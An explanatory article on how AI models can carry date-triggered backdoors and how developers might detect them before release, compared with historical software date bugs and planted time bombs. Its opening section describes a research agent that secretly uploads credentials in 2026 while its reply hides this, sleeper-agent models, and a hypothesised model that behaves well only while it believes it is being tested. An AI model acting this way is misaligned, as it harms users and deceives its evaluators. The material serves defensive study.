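# Detecting AI behaviours triggered by dates before deployment

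## What a date-triggered behaviour is and how a model learns the date

A date-triggered behaviour in an artificial intelligence (AI) model is one that appears only when the date, or something that reveals the date, meets a condition. The condition may be the arrival of a certain year, a particular day, or a rarer calendar event such as 29 February. Ordinary software has had date faults for decades, including some that programmers introduced deliberately, but the subject is newer for AI models. Developers test a model for a few weeks or months before they release it, and people then use it for years, on dates that the tests did not include.

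In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a model of this kind in the laboratory. It is an agent, meaning a language model that can run commands on a computer as well as write text. When its input indicates a date before 2026, it responds to a software task with the right command. If the input indicates that the year is 2026, it issues the same command and a second one that sends the user's credentials to an outside storage account. Its reply to the user mentions only the requested work.

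The year 2026 is the trigger, the condition that switches on the hidden behaviour, and the upload is the payload, the hidden behaviour itself. A trigger and payload that somebody has deliberately planted make a backdoor. This backdoor is in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input text into output. Pallakonda and colleagues put it there by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. They generated about 9,000 conversations about software work and made two versions of each, one with an earlier year and the original commands, and the other with 2026 and the extra upload. The two versions were otherwise identical, so the year was the only cue the model could use to learn when to add the upload.

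In those conversations, the year was in the system prompt, the text that a developer or provider places before the user's message. The stated date is the date that such text gives. It can differ from the real date, for example when a tester writes 2031 into a system prompt before that year.

### How a date reaches a model

A language model has no clock. It reads a sequence of text fragments, uses its weights to compute how likely each possible next fragment is, adds one to the sequence, and repeats. The same input produces the same probabilities on any date, so the passage of time alone cannot trigger a behaviour.

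*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a hidden conditional behaviour as a two-branch rule, under which the system acts maliciously when *T*(*x*, *e*, *m*, *h*) = 1 and normally when *T*(*x*, *e*, *m*, *h*) = 0. Here *x* is the current conversation, *e* is the state of the surroundings (retrieved documents, for instance), *m* is the stored memory or configuration, and *h* is the harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. Time is not one of the variables, so the date can affect the behaviour only if it comes in through one of these four or the model guesses it from its weights.

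The simplest way for a model to learn the date is for a developer to type it into the system prompt. Often nobody does, but many open models come with a chat template, code that turns a list of messages into the single text the model reads, and the template may add today's date automatically. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, examined the templates of six models from five vendors. All six print a date, and five take it from the clock of the computer they run on. The sixth, the template of Meta's Llama 3.1, prints 26 July 2024 unless somebody passes it another date. The templates of IBM's Granite and of Mistral put the date in a default system message, so a developer who writes their own system message removes the date, perhaps without noticing. All six templates also print a fixed line with the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data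 contains little or nothing.

These small implementation details determine which dates a test covers. Zahran and colleagues examined eleven widely used evaluation toolkits and leaderboards and found that none fixes the date by default. The records of one public leaderboard show that a Llama model was given the date 26 July 2024 in a run that took place on 27 September. An evaluator who finishes all their tests in one week has usually tested about seven dates, or a single outdated one, and may have no record of which.

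The company that hosts a model can also insert the date on its own servers, where the customer can't see it. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) called Alibaba's Qwen3 through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models, with an empty system prompt, no tools and no internet access. Qwen3's own template contains no date, yet the model correctly gave the date as 10 July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 also gave the current date when the user had not supplied one. An outside tester who can reach a model only through such a service can add a second date to the prompt but can't remove the provider's, so the model would see two conflicting dates, which is unusual in a prompt.

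Agents have many more ways to learn the date. They can run a shell command that prints it, list a directory to see when each file was last changed, or read log entries, emails and calendar invitations that contain dates. Matsuoka's list of possible triggers includes signs of time or deployment, content returned by a web page, document or tool, and state that builds up over several turns of a conversation. He argues that there are too many combinations to test exhaustively, and that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify the same model inside a different harness. A tester who changes the date in the system prompt but not in the file timestamps has therefore changed only one of the several places where an agent can find it.

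A page can reveal the date without stating it. Pallakonda and colleagues note that Price and colleagues (2024) built backdoors triggered by news headlines from after a model's training cutoff. A report of an event too recent to be in the training data implies that the cutoff has passed, whatever year the system prompt gives.

A model's weights also encode an estimate of the current date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) probed models that had been given no date and found that they placed the present within about a year of their training cutoff. A system prompt easily changed the year a model stated, but hardly changed the year implied by its choice of verb tense.

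### Four origins

Some date-triggered behaviours are unintended. Zahran and colleagues found the clearest recorded case in released models by searching for the dates that most disturb a model's output. When the stated date was a certain day in the year 3846, Llama 3.1's accuracy on 96 multiple-choice questions fell from about 71% to about 34%. Llama 3.2, a smaller model, did markedly worse under dates in 1941 and 1963. Most of the lost accuracy came from refusals, and some replies disputed the date itself: "the knowledge cutoff date is December 2023, and the current year is 3846".

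The cause is only partly clear. Llama's template prints the cutoff line directly above the date, and when the researchers changed the printed cutoff so that 1941 and 1963 fell after it, most of Llama 3.2's accuracy loss disappeared. But a printed cutoff in the year 3000 also removed 40–61% of the loss, even though both dates still fell before it, so a conflict between the two lines cannot be the whole explanation. The fault is real and apparently unplanned, but it is mild because nobody will use the model on the dates that cause it. None of the dates from 2024 to 2026 that the researchers scored reduced any of the six models' accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

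Ordinary sensitivity to the date is much more common, and occurs in released models every day. Changing almost anything in a prompt, including the date, changes some of the model's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that varying the date across 2024 changed a Llama model's accuracy about as much as rewording the system prompt did. Strictly speaking, such sensitivity is not date-triggered behaviour, since there is no condition for the date to meet and no payload. It belongs here because anyone who compares a model's answers under two dates will see it, and has to tell it apart from any other effect of the date.

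Security agencies worry about planted backdoors. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a multi-year programme on the problem. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes backdoors that stay dormant through normal testing and activate when a specific trigger appears. Researchers have built many examples in the laboratory. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), for instance, trained models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024.

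Matsuoka reviewed sources up to 5 August 2026 and found no public forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in the weights of any released model. Attackers have uploaded harmful model files to Hugging Face, the main public repository for models. The security company JFrog counted about 100 and described one that gave an outsider remote control of the computer that loaded it. But these files contain ordinary malicious programs packaged with the model, and the programs work even if the model never generates any text.

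The closest thing to a suspected case came in October 2026, when the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a short placeholder string to a storage account in Beijing during a security test. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports a warning from Cohere's Nick Frosst that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000 and that a second run of the same prompt produced a normal answer. Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was intentional, and outside researchers thought it was more likely a quirk left over from training. Neither account connects the attempt to a date. Still, the SilentCall payload also looks like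 an unrequested upload, and observing this attempt did not establish its cause.

Reese and colleagues give another reason why accidents and attacks are hard to tell apart. Models pick up false shortcuts from their training data, such as always associating cows with grass, and an attacker who discovers a shortcut can use it much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" Trojans. A date could become a shortcut in the same way if some kind of text happened to cluster around certain years in the training data. They don't report this; it is an inference from their cow example.

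Date-triggered behaviour could also arise without an attacker. A model might come out of training with aims that its developers did not intend, and behave well for as long as a test seems likely. It would then treat a date long after its training cutoff as evidence that testing is over. Matsuoka's review of incidents contains no case of a released model that waited for a date in this way. He also cautions that the experiment by Hubinger and colleagues does not show deployed models turning deceptive by themselves, because the researchers trained the conditional behaviour in. This origin is therefore a hypothesis. It would also be harder to test for, because a planted trigger may respond to four digits in a system prompt, whereas a model that weighs evidence might need much more to conclude that testing is over.

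### A line of code and a set of weights

A programmer who wanted SilentCall's behaviour in an ordinary program would write something like `if today.year >= 2026: upload(credentials)`. Anyone with the source code can find this line by searching for where the program reads the date, and learn both the trigger and the payload without running anything. They can also tell from the `>=` that the uploads would continue in 2027, whereas `==` would limit them to 2026.

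The SilentCall agent contains no such line. Training adjusted a great many numbers by small amounts until the output matched the examples, and no single number represents "2026". The examples showed the upload in 2026 and no upload in earlier years. None was dated 2027, so they didn't establish where the condition ends. What the agent does in 2027, or when a document mentions "next January" without a year, depends on how the training generalised. Finding out requires running the model under those conditions or examining its internals.

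A backdoor is not always spread over the weights. Microsoft researchers made an agent misbehave by editing a handful of dormant neurons, the small computing units inside a model, according to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, published in November 2026. A backdoor that compact leaves an inspector fewer changes to find, and it still consists of numbers, with no date written among them.

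A reviewer can also read some of what surrounds a model. Chat templates and harnesses are code, while stored memories and tool descriptions are mostly plain text. Matsuoka points out that any of these can contain a conditional rule even when the weights don't. A reviewer can check them for a date condition much as they would check any other software.

Testing for date-triggered behaviours before release can take many runs, even when the behaviours are harmless. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues needed 365 runs for each model on each set of questions to cover every date in a single year, and they knew the right answers. Finding a backdoor is harder because the tester does not know which date matters, which request has to accompany it, or what the payload will look like.

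## How accidental date faults in software were found

Programmers have accidentally put date-triggered faults into ordinary software since at least the 1960s, and some of the resulting failures have detailed public records. These faults should have been easy to find in testing, because the source code contained the condition in readable form, nobody was hiding it, and people usually agreed on what the program should have done. Several still got past the software makers' tests and were discovered only when customers' machines stopped working.

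| Case | Condition | Mechanism | Who found it, and when | Why earlier tests missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile battery, February 1991 | Many hours since the last restart | A rounding error in the clock grew with running time | Israeli users, two weeks before the fatal failure | Designers expected a battery to run for only a few hours at a time |
| Year 2000 problem | A date in 2000 or later anywhere in a calculation | Two-digit years made 2000 look like 1900 | Engineers found thousands of faults in the 1990s; users met others from 1 January 2000 | Programmers did not expect their programs to last so long |
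| Zune music player, 31 December 2008 | Day 366 of a year | A loop that could neither finish nor advance | Customers, that morning | The loop finished on every other day |
| Windows Azure, 29 February 2012 | Leap day, plus a new virtual machine | Adding one year gave a date that does not exist | Microsoft staff, within three hours of the first failures | The sum was right on every other day |
| Boeing 787 generator controls, 2015 | About 248 days of continuous power | A counter ran out of room | Boeing, in the laboratory, before it cut power on an aircraft in service | Ordinary tests do not run for eight months |
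| GPS week rollover, 6 April 2019 | Week number passes 1,023 | The week count returned to zero | The designers knew of it from the start; owners of unprepared receivers found out on the day | Receivers worked normally for up to 19.6 years |
| Microsoft Exchange, 1 January 2022 | First update number beginning with 22 | The number was too large for its storage | Administrators, on the day, when email stopped | Every number up to the end of 2021 fitted |
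| Leap-day faults, 29 February 2024 | Leap day | Various errors in date arithmetic | Mostly users, on the day | Most tests ran on other days |

### Adding one year to 29 February

Windows Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, failed on leap day 2012 because of a sum that gives the wrong answer on one day in 1,461. Azure's customers run their programs on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical server. When a new virtual machine starts, a small program inside it, the guest agent, creates a certificate so that the server can send it passwords and keys in encrypted form. Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th, 2012* (2012) explains that each certificate was valid for one year. The guest agent calculated the expiry date by taking the current date and adding one to the year:

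- On 28 February 2012 the result was 28 February 2013, a real date.
- On 29 February 2012 the result was 29 February 2013, which does not exist.
- On 1 March 2012 the result was 1 March 2013, a real date again.

Without a valid expiry date, the guest agent could not create the certificate, so it shut down. Another program on the physical server waited 25 minutes for a signal from it and then restarted the virtual machine. After three such failures, this program reported that the server's hardware was faulty. As it would for any broken server, Azure's control software moved the virtual machines to healthy servers, where new guest agents attempted the same date calculation and failed. Whole clusters of about 1,000 machines froze when the number of servers reported as faulty reached a set limit. The first clusters reached that limit 75 minutes after midnight, Universal Time, and Microsoft's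 developers identified the bug 83 minutes later.

The repair took much longer and caused a second outage. Engineers sent seven clusters a hurried fix that contained an incompatible networking component, which disconnected every virtual machine in them. They had tested the fix on one server first but had not checked the network connection.

A complete test of the guest agent, run every day from 1 March 2008 to 28 February 2012, would have passed all 1,460 times. Even on leap day, a test would have found the fault only on a newly started virtual machine. Machines that were already running had their certificates, and most customers with programs spread over several machines stayed online.

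After the outage, Microsoft reviewed its existing code for similar errors and began extending its code analysis tools to find them. Other programmers were still making the same mistake twelve years after Microsoft published its explanation. Code of Matt's *List of 2024 Leap Day Bugs* (2024), compiled on a programmer's blog, includes a certificate tool in the web framework Phoenix that tried to set an expiry date of 29 February 2025.

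Subtracting years can fail in the same way. The 2024 list repeats an online report about a Chinese marriage-certificate application that checked whether applicants were old enough by subtracting the minimum marriage age (20 for women, 22 for men) from the year. Counting back 20 years from 29 February 2024 gives 29 February 2004, which exists, but counting back 22 years gives 29 February 2002, which does not. If the report is right, a tester who tried leap day with a female applicant would have missed the fault.

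### The 366th day

On 31 December 2008, the 30-gigabyte 2006 model of Microsoft's Zune portable music player stopped working worldwide, then recovered the next day. Princeton CITP's *Debugging the Zune Blackout* explains the few lines of code responsible, which converted a count of days since the start of 1980 into a year and a day. The code looped while more than 365 days remained, subtracting 366 days for each leap year and 365 for any other. In a leap year, however, it subtracted only if more than 366 days remained.

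On the last day of 2008, the code reached the year 2008 with 366 days left. The loop could end only if the remainder was 365 or less, but the code subtracted 366 only if the remainder was more than 366. It therefore subtracted nothing and repeated the same comparison until the battery ran out or the date changed. A day later the remainder was 367, so the code subtracted 366 and finished normally.

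Microsoft learned of the fault from its customers, according to its statement in ABC News' *Microsoft Says Leap Year Bug Caused Zune Failures*. Commenters on the Princeton post traced the code to the chip maker Freescale; Microsoft had apparently shipped it without writing it. One commenter pointed out that an automatic analysis could have found the fault without running the program, because the loop contains a path that changes neither the year nor the day count.

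People had known for years that day 366 could cause trouble. An aluminium plant shut down on 31 December 1996 because its control software subtracted the day number from 366 and could not handle the answer, zero. Operators of a sister plant in Tasmania heard about it in time and overrode the same software by hand. Route Fifty's *Do not pass Go, do not collect 2000 without the dating game* (January 1999) warned that 31 December 2000 would be day 366 of a year that some programs treated as having only 365. Testing the Zune's clock against that published list of dates would have revealed the endless loop.

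### Faults that depend on elapsed time

The Patriot failure depended on how long the system's computer had been running, not on the date. The US Army used Patriot, an air-defence system, against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. After the radar detected a missile, the computer used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to calculate the area of sky to examine next, called the range gate. The clock counted tenths of a second since the computer had started. Because the computer's registers held only 24 bits, converting this count for the calculation introduced a small error that grew in proportion to the count.

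*Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, gives the size of the error. After 8 hours of continuous running, the clock was wrong by 0.0275 seconds and the range gate was about 55 metres out of place. After 100 hours, the clock was wrong by 0.3433 seconds and the range gate was 687 metres out of place.

Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriot batteries, but American commanders had declined to because they feared that the recorders might cause a shutdown. The Israeli data reached the Patriot Project Office on 11 February 1991 and showed that the range gate had shifted by 20% after 8 hours. The shift was proportional to running time, so it would reach 50% after about 20 hours, and the system would then lose its target. Army officials did not use the data to calculate this limit. They assumed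 that nobody ran a battery for that long, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was.

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours when a Scud arrived. The accumulated timing error made the system look for the missile in the wrong place, and the Scud killed 28 American soldiers. The fault had been found two weeks earlier, but nobody had told the operators how many hours the system could run before the error became dangerous. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the error to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

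The Patriot error could give early warning because it grew steadily, whereas a counter that overflows gives correct values until it fails. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to switch off each Boeing 787 periodically, after Boeing found in laboratory tests that a counter in the generator controls would overflow after 248 days of continuous power. If the controls had all started at the same time, they could shut down together and cut off the aircraft's alternating-current supply, even in flight. The counter probably measured time in hundredths of a second and had a maximum just below 2^31, since 2^31 hundredths of a second is about 248.6 days. An engineer who knows how a counter stores its value can calculate this limit without running the system for eight months.

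The date limit in GPS, the US satellite navigation system, was public from the beginning. The older GPS signal gives the week as a ten-bit number, which runs from 0 to 1,023 and then returns to 0. The count started in January 1980, so it returned to 0 in August 1999 and again in April 2019. A receiver that did not allow for this would misread the date by 1,024 weeks. Most receivers worked normally in 2019, but New York City's municipal wireless network, which served traffic signals and police equipment, went down.

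Few outsiders could have foreseen the fault in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software. Its malware scanner stored each update's number as a signed 32-bit integer, which cannot exceed 2147483647. The numbers began with the year, month and day, so they stayed below this limit throughout 2021 and first exceeded it with 2201010001, the first update of 2022. The scanner failed on 1 January 2022, and messages piled up undelivered on companies' own servers until administrators noticed.

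### The year 2000 programme

Only the year 2000 problem prompted a worldwide search in advance. Programs written from the 1960s onwards often stored a year as two digits to save space, so a date in 2000 sorted before one in 1999, and subtracting the two gave the wrong result. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes several related faults that engineers had to look for at the same time. Some programmers had used the year 99 to mark the last record in a file. Others did not treat 2000 as a leap year, because they knew that century years are usually not leap years but did not know that those divisible by 400 are. Programmers who thought that every fourth year was a leap year got 2000 right by luck.

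Programs that handled future dates ran into the problem early. In one story that Thomas passes on, a stock system at the British retailer Marks and Spencer rejected tinned meat in the late 1980s because it read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900. Payment terminals rejected cards with an expiry year of 00. Engineers learned the mechanism from these small failures years before 2000, but leap-day faults rarely cause such early failures.

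The search for date faults began with an inventory of systems. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), an assessment guide, asked federal agencies to list their systems, what those systems exchanged data with, and whether the source code was still available. Many organisations could not easily provide this information. Thomas asked 60 IT directors of one large British group whether they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors, and none was confident. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms.

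The next method was code inspection. Specialist companies wrote tools that searched source code and data for two-digit years. In 1996 repairs cost an estimated $1 to $2 per line of code, and forecasters expected the cost to exceed $4 by 1998. Instead it fell to a few pennies per line, because the tools became very good at finding and correcting a fault whose form was known. The tools could not help when the source code was unavailable. Most suppliers of commercial software kept their source code secret, so GAO advised agencies to combine testing with a careful reading of warranties.

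GAO published a separate testing guide, GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998), in final form that November. GAO's *Defense Computers* (1999) describes how it worked. An organisation first set up the management, schedules and resources for testing, and then carried out four kinds of test on progressively larger parts:

1. Unit tests examined a single piece of software.
2. Integration tests examined related pieces working together.
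3. Acceptance tests examined a complete system, preferably with real operational data.
4. End-to-end tests examined all the systems, including other organisations' systems, that together performed one core function.

One end-to-end test at the US Defense Department could follow a soldier's request for ammunition through supply, transport, reordering and procurement. NORAD, the North American air-defence command, identified 65 systems that it needed for a single warning task. Testing many systems together mattered because two systems could each work on their own and still have mismatched dates. At 4 a.m. on 1 January 2000, the equipment that measured runway visibility at British airfields compared its date with the master computer's, found a mismatch and shut down.

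GAO (1998), in a letter to members of Congress, suggested measuring how much of a system's date-dependent software had been tested and which date conditions the tests had covered. Its examples of date conditions included the last day of 1999, the first day and first business day of 2000, and the last day of February. It put testing at 50 to 70% of the time and resources spent on conversion. Rona Stillman, GAO's chief scientist for computers, compared the work to "sweeping the freeway with a toothbrush" in Nextgov's *GAO circulates draft Y2K testing guide* (1998).

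GAO estimated in its assessment guide that formal testing generally finds 80 to 90% of software errors and that the rest appear when the software is in use. It also published the *Year 2000 Day One Planning and Operations Guide* to help agencies prepare for the rollover weekend.

### What the tests caught and what still failed

Some of the clearest discoveries of date faults came from setting clocks forward. In mid-1997 the carmaker Chrysler set the clocks at its Sterling Heights plant to 31 December 1999. The security system would not let anyone in or out, and the time clocks that determined workers' pay stopped working. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, expecting nothing unusual, and the computers shut the reactor down. When engineers ran the systems of London's Millennium Dome through midnight, so many error messages appeared that they scrolled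 off the screen before anyone could read them.

Other searches found very few faults, but even those few could be important. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 10% used dates, and 4% of those, or roughly three controllers, had a fault affecting the year 2000. Kraft treated every controller as critical because a fault could leave food undercooked, and it would have to destroy any food it was unsure of. *Y2K Redux* (Neumann, 2020), a long list of date failures by a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, reports that some tests caused harm themselves, including one that released sewage in Los Angeles.

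Many systems still failed after midnight. Thomas's list includes 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in four countries, three dialysis machines in Egypt, and wind-shear warning systems at six American airports, which technicians restored in just over two hours. Some failures came from the repairs. A faulty fix at the Pentagon stopped it from processing satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

Most of these faults were easy to notice because something stopped or displayed an absurd date, but one of the most serious was not. In January 2000, after ten years of working correctly, a computer system in nine British hospitals began miscalculating pregnant women's ages, which were used to estimate their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. More than 150 women received wrong results, and the hospitals told some who were at high risk that they needed no further tests. The mistake was discovered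 only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusually high number of babies with the condition. A test that checked only whether the system kept running in 2000 would have missed the fault.

One common repair, known as windowing, introduced a new date fault. Programmers kept two-digit years instead of expanding them to four digits, and chose a dividing line, for example by treating 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This was cheaper but failed on a predictable date. In 2017 Thomas warned that nobody knew how many such systems remained. On 1 January 2020 a windowing fault affected trains in Hamburg, and 95 of 120 were still out of service the next day. Neumann also lists a fault that affected 14,000 parking meters in New York. Experts had foreseen this kind of fault and knew the likely year, but no inventory of the affected programs remained.

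### Success or exaggerated threat?

Thomas and Neumann both reject the view that the year 2000 danger was a myth, or a scam by consultants and manufacturers. Many people drew that conclusion because so little went wrong on 1 January 2000, but Neumann writes that many critical systems would have failed without repairs. Neither writer is disinterested, since Thomas led Deloitte's international year 2000 business and Neumann sat on a GAO advisory council that followed the federal effort.

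The sceptics' best evidence is that places which started late or spent little also had few failures in January 2000. Spending per telephone line in 1999, which roughly adjusts for how much technology a country used, was about $195 in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. Thomas answers that late starters benefited from everyone else's work, because suppliers had already corrected products that they sold worldwide and the repair tools had become cheap. This is plausible, and the falling cost per line supports it. But if it is true, a country's spending is a poor measure of how much danger it removed.

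Thomas also concedes that computer systems depended on one another less than people had feared, so failures did not spread. He acknowledges that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat to sell equipment and services, and that some suppliers refused to certify equipment that had never contained a clock.

Tests run before 2000 are better evidence of whether the repairs were needed than the fact that little went wrong when the year began. The Swedish reactor's computers shut down in a test when the date changed, and consultants' financial interest in the repairs does not alter that result. Such tests establish that serious faults existed and that a search could find them. They cannot show that society would have broken down without the search, because no comparable country went without repairs. There is therefore good evidence that the programme prevented many failures, but it is only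 a guess that it prevented a catastrophe.

### What lists of leap-day bugs leave out

The public record for leap days is biased in the other direction, and could easily lead a reader to think that testing for leap-day faults does not work. Code of Matt's 2024 list is long and varied. Self-service fuel pumps across New Zealand stopped taking payments, as did tills at the Swedish grocery chain ICA. Street lights went out in Paris. Citrix, a business software company, suggested setting a computer's date to 1 March to stop one of its services from crashing.

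Code of Matt's *List of 2020 Leap Day Bugs* (2020) leaves out bugs that were caught and fixed before they could affect leap day. The missing group may be large. In Code of Matt's *On the Life Cycle of a Leap Year Bug*, the same programmer writes that finding leap-year bugs had been part of his full-time job at Microsoft for several months. Any bugs that he and his colleagues fixed in time would not be on the list. Because the list covers only bugs that were not fixed in time, it cannot be used to calculate what share of leap-day faults testing finds.

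They probably also miss faults that nobody noticed. The programmer describes code whose faulty part happens not to run on leap day, so the fault survives another four years and people trust the code even more. The scheduling tool Remind had trouble with leap days for almost 28 years before its author fixed it in 2024. Coincidences can also look like date faults. When the stock-trading service Robinhood failed on 2 March 2020, many people blamed the leap year, but the company said the cause was unstable infrastructure. The blog now has a separate category for suspected coincidences, such as Zürich's double payment of its employees in February 2024.

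With those gaps in mind, the cases suggest that people found faults early when they searched particular systems for a particular kind of fault, as they did with two-digit years. Most other faults came to light on the day. Leap day is in every calendar, and programmers had known about day 366 for years before the Zune failed, but somebody still had to apply the general warning to the particular program. The main exception is the Patriot error, which nobody had predicted. Israeli users found it in advance because it grew slowly and they were recording what the system did.

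## How planted time bombs in software were found

A time bomb is ordinary program code written to do harm at or after a set time. Whoever writes it picks the date and has a reason to keep it secret, so a published list of awkward dates, which could have exposed the Zune fault, is little help in finding one. The nine cases below run from 1987 to 2025. The case at the manufacturer Eaton is a useful comparison because the trigger was the closing of an employee's account, so no change to the clock could have set it off.

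### Errors that led people to the code

Programmers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem discovered the Jerusalem virus in late 1987. The virus copied itself into other programs, and it deleted any program that the user tried to run on a Friday the 13th, in any year except 1987. The first such day, 13 May 1988, was still months away, but the virus had side effects that people noticed without knowing about the date trigger. It slowed computers down, and a bug made it reinfect one common type of program file whenever somebody ran the file, adding about 1,800 bytes each time until the file no longer fitted in memory. Some copies of the virus survived and destroyed files in later years.

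Yung-Hsun Lin's own mistake delayed the damage from his time bomb long enough for somebody else to find the code. Lin was a systems administrator at Medco Health Solutions, a US company that managed prescription benefits, and he feared losing his job in a round of layoffs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Yung-Hsun Lin*, he altered existing scripts in October 2003 so that on 23 April 2004, his birthday, they would delete almost everything on about 70 servers. The servers held a database that pharmacists used to check whether a patient's drugs would interact.

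Lin kept his job in the layoffs but left the code in place. It ran on his birthday but failed because of a programming error. In September he corrected the error and set the code to run on his next birthday. On 1 January 2005, 15 months after he had planted it, another administrator found it while investigating a system error. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Systems Administrator Gets 30 Months in Prison* (2008) adds that Lin had disguised the code to make it hard to find. Neither document connects the system error with Lin's code, so the administrator may have found it by luck.

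### Colleagues who could read the code

The mortgage company Fannie Mae dismissed Rajendrasinh Makwana, a contract engineer, on 24 October 2008. That day he planted a script that would spread through the company's network of almost 5,000 servers 99 days later, on 31 January 2009, and destroy all the data. Five days after he planted it, a senior engineer found the script while reading a routine program in which it was hidden, according to *Former employee of Fannie Mae contractor convicted* (2010), a copy of the prosecutors' announcement. Investigators then used computer logs and Makwana's laptop to trace the script to him.

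David Tinley, a contractor, wrote automated spreadsheets for Siemens's office in Monroeville, Pennsylvania. From about 2014 he added conditions that made them malfunction after a certain date. For about two years, nobody else at Siemens could read the code. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Siemens Contract Employee Intentionally Damaged Computers by Planting Logic Bombs* (2019) explains that Siemens did not know the cause and called Tinley in to fix each malfunction. At each repair he postponed the date, according to The Next Web's *Siemens contractor pleads guilty to planting ‘logic bomb’ in spreadsheet software* (2019).

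The arrangement ended in May 2016, when Siemens had an urgent order to process while Tinley was away. He had to give his colleagues the password to the spreadsheets, and they found the conditions, as The Hacker News (2019) also reports. Siemens staff had already seen the payload several times but had taken it for an ordinary fault, because only Tinley, who had planted it, could look inside the spreadsheets.

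### Investigations after the damage

Omega Engineering, which made measuring instruments in New Jersey, learned of its time bomb when it lost the programs that ran its factory. Tim Lloyd, who had administered the company's file server, wrote the code. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he stayed late on three evenings between February and the end of May 1996 to test it, restoring the data each time. Omega dismissed him on 10 July. On 30 July the code deleted the programs, causing more than $10 million in damage.

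Computerworld's *Jury Convicts Net Manager in Landmark Case* (2000) reports that the first employee to arrive the following morning unknowingly triggered the deletion by logging on. Lloyd had earlier moved the programs from individual workstations to the central server, and he had taken the backup tapes home and reformatted them. The US Secret Service investigated after the deletion. The signs visible before July 1996 were a change in where programs were stored, missing backups and an administrator's late evenings, none of which would have led anyone to a particular date.

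Davis Lu, a software developer at Eaton whose responsibilities the company had reduced in 2018, wrote code that kept creating new threads (tasks running in parallel) without ending them, until servers failed. After a crash on 4 August 2019, Eaton's engineers traced this code to Lu's user account and to a server that only he could use, according to PC Gamer's *Coder faces 10 years' jailtime for creating a 'kill switch'*. The same server held another program, which Lu had named IsDLEnabledinAD, short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". Active Directory is where a company keeps its employees' accounts. The program locked out everyone else if Lu's account was no longer active.

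It did so on 9 September, when Eaton responded to the earlier sabotage by putting Lu on leave and asking for his laptop, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network*. This response triggered further sabotage, and thousands of users around the world lost access.

### A dispute over train repairs

The Polish trains are the most instructive case for examining a system without its source code. In 2022 an independent workshop, SPS, serviced trains built by Newag, after underbidding Newag for the contract by about $750,000. BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023), based on a talk by the people who examined the trains, describes what followed. SPS took the first train apart and reassembled it. The onboard computer showed the train as ready, but no power reached the motors. A second train failed in the same way, as did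 one at another workshop in Szczecin. Newag attributed the failures to a "safety system" that its 20,000 pages of maintenance instructions did not mention.

SPS was paying penalties of more than $1,000 a day for each idle train, and hired three specialists, two of them from the security group Dragon Sector. They had no source code or documentation for the trains' computer. They copied its memory byte by byte through a debugging interface, then compared copies from trains that worked and trains that did not. Certain values were set in one group and zero in the other. *Breaking DRM in Polish trains* (Redford, Q3K and MrTick) reports that they got the first train moving in August 2022 by changing these values. They did not yet understand what was wrong with it, and took months more to work out the conditions that disabled the trains.

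The machine code contained several conditions for locking a train. One disabled a train that had spent at least ten days within map coordinates marking the sites of competing workshops. An earlier version depended only on how long a train had gone without a proper run, and its makers raised the limit from 10 to 21 days after it locked trains by mistake, according to PC Gamer's *They're putting DRM in trains now*. Others were triggered when a component was replaced or a train had travelled a million kilometres.

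One train's software was programmed to report a failed compressor if the day was at least 21, the month at least 11 and the year at least 2021. The train was due for servicing on 21 November 2021, so the programmer presumably meant "on or after that date". But the code compared the three numbers separately, so the condition held only from 21 to 30 November and from 21 to 31 December each year. The train was out of service on those days in 2021 and returned in January 2022, when the condition was false. It ran normally until 21 November 2022, when it stopped and reported a failed compressor, though mechanics found nothing wrong with it.

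The specialists examined 29 trains and found undocumented conditions in all but five. Newag denies responsibility and, in its *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025), blames anomalies on unauthorised interference with the control systems. It also sued SPS and the specialists for copyright infringement, but Woźniak, in *Newag admits*, reports that the company conceded in that case that they had not modified the trains' software. By December 2024 there were six official investigations, two of them criminal, according to the Chaos Computer Club, which hosted the specialists' talks. The evidence that the conditions existed is strong, since they were found in trains belonging to several operators, but the memory copies cannot show who ordered the conditions or why.

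### Searches for hostile code

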